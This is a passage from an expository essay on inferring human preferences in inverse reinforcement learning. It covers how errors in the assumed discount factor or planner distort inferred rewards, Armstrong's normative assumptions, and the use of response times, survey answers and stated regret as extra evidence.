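The modeller can't use her behaviour to calculate the KL divergence either, because the divergence depends on the true reward. At the true value of 10, the patient model predicts that she takes the snack 0.1% of the time, but she takes it 73% of the time. The fitting procedure removes this discrepancy by setting the value to 2, where the model also predicts 73%.

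For myopia, Hong and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor:

$$\mathrm{KL} \;\le\; \frac{2\,k\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

Here *k* is the number of actions, *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward, and γ̃ and γ\* are the assumed and true discount factors. With four actions, rewards of up to 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.89, the limit is about 7.3. A model within that limit could give less than a 1-in-1,000 chance to an action the person always takes, so the guarantee is useful only for much smaller errors.

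In experiments, the reward error grew slowly and smoothly with the planner error. One experiment used data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them, then tried assumed planners that ranged from nearly optimal play to this imitation. The closer the assumed planner was to real play, the more accurately they inferred the pad's position. This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, the pad's position, so the experiment could not test whether a reward could be mistaken for its opposite. Training the imitation also relied on knowing where the players were trying to land.

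### Why any error in the discount factor can matter

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a single best-fitting reward, for leaving log-concavity largely unexamined, and for comparing reward functions by the distance between their numerical values. Doubling every reward changes those values a lot without changing what the person wants. A very small reward function and its negative have nearly the same values, but they rank all policies in opposite orders.

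To compare two reward functions, Skalse and Abate first remove differences that don't affect how they rank policies, then measure how far apart their directions are. The distance is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if the directions are opposite. They prove that any error in the assumed discount factor makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 (60 degrees) between the inferred and true rewards. The result covers optimal and softmax agents, provided that their actions affect what happens next and the reward can be any function. The same is true of any error in the assumed dynamics of the environment.

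A small error in the discount factor can reverse the inferred preference when rewards nearly cancel. Suppose going to the gym has a reward of −91 now and 100 one step later, while staying at home has a reward of 0. A woman with a discount factor of 0.9 values going at −91 + 90 = −1, so she usually stays at home. An observer who knows about the 100 but assumes a discount factor of 0.88 infers an immediate reward of −89, because −89 + 88 is also −1. With the woman's actual discount factor, the inferred rewards make going worth −89 + 90 = 1, which is better than staying at home. With larger rewards, an even smaller error would reverse the preference.

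In this example, the change from −91 to −89 is small by Hong and colleagues' measure, while Skalse and Abate's measure responds to the reversed preference. A helper who acts on the inferred rewards loses 1 each time the woman goes to the gym, however large the cancelling rewards are. Whether that loss is serious depends on what else the helper decides for her.

Small errors in the policy itself can have the same effect. Someone who barely prefers the snack might take it 50.2% of the time, and someone who barely prefers the health benefit might take the snack 49.8% of the time. Skalse and Abate prove that a model guarantees protection from such errors only if very different rewards always produce clearly different policies. Softmax and all other models whose policies change continuously with the reward fail this condition if every reward of a given size is possible.

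A wrong inverse temperature is harmless by their measure if the observer knows the whole policy, because it only rescales the reward. They had already shown this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Overestimating the inverse temperature was harmful in Ghosal and colleagues' work because they had only five answers about each reward. They also scaled every reward vector to the same length, so the inferred rewards couldn't grow or shrink to make up for a wrong *c*.

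For other errors, Skalse and Abate prove that the softmax model is safe only if the person behaves like a softmax chooser whose reward is close to her true one. A snack-taker with a discount factor of 0.9 meets this condition because she acts like a patient person who values the benefit at 9 instead of 10. If her factor is 0.2, she acts like a patient person who prefers the snack, so she doesn't meet it.

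Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid their negative results about discounting and dynamics, as long as the true reward is not among them. A learned population prior also narrows the range of plausible rewards. But in the shared-bias example, the true average value of the health benefit lies eight standard deviations from the centre of the prior learned from 1,000 people, so the prior almost rules out what a typical person wants.

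## Evidence and assumptions from outside behaviour

In the shared-bias example, the observer could not have learned that people were impatient from more choices of the same kind. She could instead adopt an assumption about what counts as wanting something or making a mistake, or record something besides people's choices, such as how long they take to choose or what they say afterwards.

### Normative assumptions

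Armstrong's blog post *Normative assumptions: regret* defines a normative assumption as one that distinguishes between planner–reward pairs with the same policy. An observer can build it into her prior or apply it as an extra update when she sees a certain kind of event, and the two are equivalent. In the health-plan example, she starts at 9 to 1 in favour of taste over error. If she assumes that people who chose plan B in error are four times as likely to complain as people who chose it out of taste, one complaint moves the odds to 9 to 4. She can't determine from the record of choices and complaints whether four is the right number.

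Armstrong concludes that a normative assumption is part of what defines a person's reward, not a means of finding it. One commenter objected that this conclusion takes moral anti-realism for granted, and that his post fits equally well with a realist view. On that view, there could be a fact about what the person wants even if her behaviour doesn't reveal it.

### Alice's poker hand

The impossibility theorems cover only behaviour, so in an appendix Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their poker example, Alice has a full house that only four tens can beat. Bob is unlikely to have four tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can fold and give Bob the money, or call and let the better hand win. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter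 him by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will win. The two rewards are negatives of each other, and in both cases she chooses sensibly given her beliefs.

Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each case. The first estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. An observer who could read the program in Alice's head would seem to know what she wants.

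But the observer must also know what the quantities in the program stand for, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. With its labels removed, the second program computes a number *x* from Bob's behaviour and calls when *x* is below one half. If *x* is Alice's chance of winning, she is trying to lose, but if it is Bob's, she is trying to win and believes that confident players are usually bluffing.

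The observer could check over many hands which outcome *x* predicts. Suppose confident players usually have strong cards, so *x* tends to be low when Bob wins. The observer would then conclude that *x* is Alice's chance of winning and that Alice wants Bob to win. But the record would look the same if Alice wanted the money and was wrong about bluffing. To interpret the program, the observer therefore has to make a new assumption, that people's beliefs are mostly accurate. An experimenter could test Alice's beliefs by paying her for correct guesses about her opponents' cards, but this assumes that Alice wants the payment.

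### Agreement about who is being irrational

People can't directly observe how another person's mind works, yet they regularly attribute wants and mistakes to each other and often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their result also applies to people. They infer that people must share priors that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation.

The first half of this inference is sound if people have only behaviour to go on. The second half is less certain, because people also notice their own thoughts and feelings and hear others explain themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann's own evidence suggests that people learn some of the shared prior from those around them. The study comparing American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour found that the explanations differed by age as well as culture. It attributed these differences to contrasting cultural ideas of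 what a person is, not to differences in information.

Agreement could still be evidence about rewards. People have similar brains and can introspect on their own, so a judge who says "he misread the clause" may be drawing on knowledge of how such mistakes happen. Suppose judges call a choice of plan B an error 80% of the time when it is one and 30% of the time when it isn't. Each independent verdict of "error" multiplies the odds of error by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Three such verdicts turn odds of 9 to 1 that the choice reflects taste into odds of about 2 to 1 that it was an error.

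If the judges all learned the same rule about which plan a sensible person wants, their verdicts are not independent. A thousand verdicts then provide no more evidence than one, and the odds are still 3.4 to 1 in favour of taste. If judges would call the choice an error whether or not it was one, even the first verdict provides no evidence. To measure the 80% and the 30%, researchers need cases where somebody already knows what the chooser wanted, such as tasks with assigned rewards.

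The case for convention is that there may be no fact for the judges to get right. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, argues that "Agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation we choose to adopt, not a fact about the world. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we treat something as a rational agent in order to predict it. In Armstrong's stance, we instead try to work out what someone prefers so that we can satisfy those preferences. He argues that the interpretation feels like a fact because people instinctively adopt much the same stance towards one another.

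One reader accepted that, in theory, simplicity can't separate a pair from its reverse, but doubted that this applied to physical people, who seem much more likely to be pursuing good outcomes competently than bad outcomes incompetently. Armstrong replied that evolution gave us machinery for modelling other humans, and that our goals and our ways of predicting people evolved together, which makes the usual reading the easiest one for us. For an outsider without that machinery, he says, a simpler explanation is that everyone is fully rational, and it "would not be wrong".

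Predictive success can't show which pair of reward function and planner is correct, since the competing pairs make the same predictions. It does give some support to a claim about mechanism, that other people's minds work like the judge's own. But the judge still has to decide which of her own impulses are wants and which are lapses.

Some of these decisions look like conventions. In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, Armstrong describes three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the first, people pay more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. In the second, they pay more because the seller complimented them instead of insulting them. The third is the same as the second, but the exchange is broadcast to the world. Armstrong would call the first a bias, the last perfectly rational and the second something in between, although the behaviour is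 the same in each. The judgement depends on whether we think the cause is the kind of thing people care about. A commenter added that if someone enjoyed anchoring on numbers, paying extra would be like buying any other pleasure.

The cultural variation counts against treating agreement as evidence in cases like these. Americans and Indians who explain the same act differently, despite having the same information, may still disagree after learning more about it. In the case of the misread clause, by contrast, the judges disagree about a belief, and someone can ask the employee what he thinks the clause means. Agreement is therefore better evidence about what people believe than about which of their motives should count.

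### Learning the assumption or inheriting it

A developer could train a model on people's judgements of what others intended. The model could learn distinctions that its developers couldn't have written down, such as when a compliment is a fair reason to pay more, but those distinctions may not be correct. Suppose one group of judges labels every choice of plan B an error and another labels it a matter of taste. A model trained on either group's labels can predict that group's remaining labels perfectly. The first model would switch all 3,000 people who chose plan B to plan A, and the second would switch nobody. Accuracy on held-out labels gives no reason to prefer either model, so relying on one means assuming that its judges are right.

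Adding a layer of checking doesn't remove the problem. Armstrong considers training a system on a database of statements that people have labelled as lies or half-truths. The labels are also human statements, so the system would be using some people's biases to assess other people's. He thinks the output would be of some use as a definition of human values, but would probably fail badly in unusual cases.

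He proposes instead that developers first identify the emotions and narratives they consider important and train a system to recognise them. Only then would the system interpret people's answers and ask its own questions. He concedes that the system would still be learning from human answers, but suspects that this approach would be more stable. He offers no experiment, and admits that different people and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies in human values very differently.

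### Response times

Measurements other than the choices themselves can replace some assumptions with others that are easier to test. Response time is the best developed example. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) uses it to infer preferences from noisy choices without assuming a particular distribution for the noise.

The model adds a random component to the value of each option, and on each occasion the person picks whichever option is worth more at that moment. The observer wants to know which option is worth more on average, but can't work this out from choice frequencies alone. If someone picks the snack over the health benefit 60% of the time, the health benefit may still be worth more to them on average, because they may slightly prefer the snack on most days and strongly prefer the health benefit on the rest.

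The new assumption is that a stronger preference at the moment of choice means a faster choice. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove, in the 2018 working-paper version, that the snack is worth at least as much on average if, by every time limit, the person has picked it at least as often as the benefit. Suppose two people each make 100 choices:

| Choices made within | First person: snack, benefit | Second person: snack, benefit |
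|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20, 10 | 5, 25 |
| 2 seconds | 45, 25 | 30, 35 |
| Any time | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |

If the first person also chooses the snack more often than the benefit at the intermediate time limits, those choices reveal a preference for the snack. The second person's choices don't establish which option she prefers, because her fastest choices, and therefore her strongest momentary preferences, were mostly for the benefit.

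The proof is short. Let *v* be the momentary difference in value, positive when the snack is worth more. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[v] = \int_0^\infty \big[P(v > s) - P(v < -s)\big]\,ds$$

Each time limit corresponds to a strength *s*, because only preferences at least that strong produce a choice within the limit. If the snack is never behind at any time limit, the bracket is never negative, so the average isn't either. The observer doesn't need to know how strength translates into seconds, as long as the translation is the same for both options.

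If the noise is also symmetric, response times can rank two options that the person has never compared. Suppose she picks a third option, *z*, over the snack 80% of the time. By symmetry, *z* leads by more than twice its average lead 20% of the time, which is a quarter of the times she chooses it. She chooses faster when the lead is larger, so the 25th percentile of her response times for *z* is how long she takes when *z* leads by exactly twice its average. The observer then finds the corresponding time for *z* against the benefit, using a percentile that depends on how often she picks *z* over the benefit. A longer time means that *z* has a smaller average lead, so the option with the longer time is the more valuable of the two.

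Which option has the higher average value depends on how values are scaled across a person's moods, and the choice of scale is itself a normative assumption. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the example of someone whose attitude to risk varies, and who chooses between 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of 20. She takes the certain 1 on 60% of occasions. If the certain 1 has a value of 1 in every mood, the gamble is worth 0.05 more on average, but if winning 20 has a value of 1 in every mood instead, the certain option is worth about 0.05 more. The response-time method sets the scale by assuming that equally fast choices reflect equally large differences in value.

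There is good evidence that easy choices are faster than hard ones. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite studies of comparing numbers, choosing favourite colours, and decisions about risk and delay. The number studies are the cleanest test, because the experimenter knows how far apart the numbers are. In the studies of risk and delay, the researchers used a softmax-type model to estimate the strength of preference from the choices, so their tests already depend on an assumption about the noise. An experimenter could also assign values to the options and check whether larger differences produce faster choices.

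None of this separates the impatient snack-taker from the patient one. Both compare 3 with 2, so the model predicts the same response times for both. It also doesn't rule out a planner that always picks the option worth less at the moment, since response speed depends only on the size of the difference.

### Timing anonymous raters

Machine-learning researchers mostly use a more specific model, the drift-diffusion model. Evidence for each option accumulates with random noise, at an average rate *v* equal to the difference in value, and the person decides when the total reaches *b* for one option or −*b* for the other. As *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes, an observer who ignores the times is left with the Bradley–Terry model. The choice probability and the average time are

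$$P(\text{first option}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2bv}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

The boundary *b* measures caution and has the same effect on choices as scale. Someone with *v* = 1 and *b* = 1 picks the better option 88% of the time, and so does someone with *v* = 0.5 and *b* = 2. But the second person takes four times as long on average (3.05 units of time compared with 0.76), so within this model, response times resolve the scale–taste confound.

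Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the model to estimate the average preference of a group of anonymous raters, even if each contributes a single choice. Their estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\, w_b(t_i)$$

where *z*<sub>i</sub> is 1 or −1 depending on the choice, and the weight *w*<sub>b</sub> depends on the response time. If *b* is 1, a choice made after 0.1 units of time has a weight of 9, one made after 0.5 a weight of about 1, and one made after 2 almost no weight. Echenique and colleagues estimate *b* mainly from how rare very fast responses are.

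In the example of the chatbot that advises students, mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 on average. But with *b* = 1, only about 30% of the students' choices favour mentioning it, and an estimate from choices alone gives −0.43. The students who need the grant care much more about it, so they decide in 0.1 units of time on average, while the others take 0.76. With enough students, weighting the choices by their decision times recovers the average value of 1.2.

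Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They compared each estimated direction of the group's preferences with a target, using a measure on which 1 is a perfect match. With 5,000 anonymous choices, their method reached about 0.998, while the choice-only method levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement is small, from about 6 or 7 degrees off to about 4. The target was also the average of estimates made from each person's choices alone, so the experiment shows that the method can recover that average without knowing who made which choice, but not that the average is what people want.

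The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary *b*, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) fixes the boundaries at ½ and −½. The paper proves that a model shown only choices can't adapt to every new kind of person, and argues that adding response times removes this obstacle. But a person who decides hastily can appear to have strong preferences. In the diffusion model, a person's average choice divided by her average response time equals *v*/*b*, the strength of her preference divided by her boundary. If her boundary is half the assumed one, her preference looks twice as strong as it is. A developer could check whether boundaries differ by giving the same raters many comparisons and estimating a boundary for each rater.

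Habits are a worse problem, because the method gives fast choices the most weight. Suppose 5% of raters pick the longer response after 0.1 units of time without reading either. With *b* = 1, each has a weight of 9, so together they add 0.45 to the estimated average value of the longer response. *ResponseRank* (2025), which also treats response time as a sign of preference strength, cautions that the relationship is complex. Response times are at least easy to collect, and *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that even experiments not designed to measure them often have usable time stamps.

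### Survey answers modelled together with choices

Hess and Rose recommended extra survey questions as another way to separate scale from taste. A modeller can ask travellers how carefully they answered and how well they understood the task, then fit one model in which a person's scale affects both her choices and her answers to these extra questions.

In the earlier covariance example, the variance of log scale could be anything from 0 to 0.4. Suppose both survey answers depend on log scale plus an error, and that neither error is related to the other or to tastes. Let the first answer have a covariance of 0.4 with each log weight, the second a covariance of 0.6 with each, and the two answers a covariance of 1.2 with each other. The variance of log scale is then

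$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{1.2} = 0.2$$

which picks out one row of the earlier table, where log tastes have a correlation of 0.33. But some people may give flattering answers to both questions. If that accounts for 0.4 of the 1.2, the variance is 0.24/0.8 = 0.3, and tastes are uncorrelated.

Asking three or more questions allows a partial check, because the formula should then give the same result for every pair of answers. That shared result could still be wrong. For example, people who care more about travel may also answer more carefully, in which case the answers partly measure taste. A better check is to vary attention directly, by giving some respondents less time or a distracting task, and see whether the answers and the consistency of their choices change together.

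*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach, studying whether an experimenter can influence people to express preferences in a way that fits the assumed model more closely. If this works, the model describes the answers better, but the developer still has to show that the influence changed only how people answer, not what their answers imply they want.

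### Stated regret and correction

People also say what they wish they had done. In the post on regret, Armstrong gives the example of someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone at random. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the iPhone. Treated only as behaviour, these remarks are sounds that she may or may not want to make. If the observer assumes that stated regret is accurate, the observer can conclude that she values the sword more.

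The assumption doesn't establish that she is rational. She might want the sword, also want to lie about it, and be so bad at lying that she tells the truth. Armstrong therefore lets her act to raise or lower her chance of getting the sword. If she tries to get it and then says that she wanted it, the simplest explanation consistent with the assumption is that she is rational in both speech and action. An explanation in which she is competent at one and perverse at the other requires a more complicated planner. Simplicity now helps choose between these explanations, which it couldn't do without the assumption about regret.

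*Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests a related assumption, that inferences from speech and from actions should mostly agree, with rules for when they don't. But, as Armstrong says, the accuracy of regret depends on context. Someone thanking a formal relative for a present may not mean it. A full list of exceptions would be long and would remove much of the simple explanation's advantage.

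The observer could ask the snack-taker the next day whether she would choose differently. Suppose the observer starts with a 5% probability that the snack-taker is impatient, and assumes that 80% of impatient people and 20% of patient people would say yes. A "yes" raises the probability to 17%, which is above the 1/8 at which a helper should steer her towards health. The observer has to ask whether she would give up the snack for the health benefit, because once she has eaten the snack, she would be glad to have the benefit as well, whether she is patient or impatient.

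The observer can check whether people who say yes tend to take the benefit when it comes without delay. If they do, their regret helps predict their choices. If they don't, either the regret is inaccurate or the two situations differ in a way that matters to them.

An observer who relies on people's corrections also has to decide which moment counts. The person who buys a gym membership may cancel it on the day she has to exercise, and regret cancelling it that evening. Each step corrects the one before, so the answer from a rule that trusts the latest correction depends on when the observer stops watching. Armstrong suggests asking people whether their regret in a given situation was genuine, and treating their answers as accurate. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions. Asking in both orders would show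 how much the answers change, but not which order reveals what the person wants.
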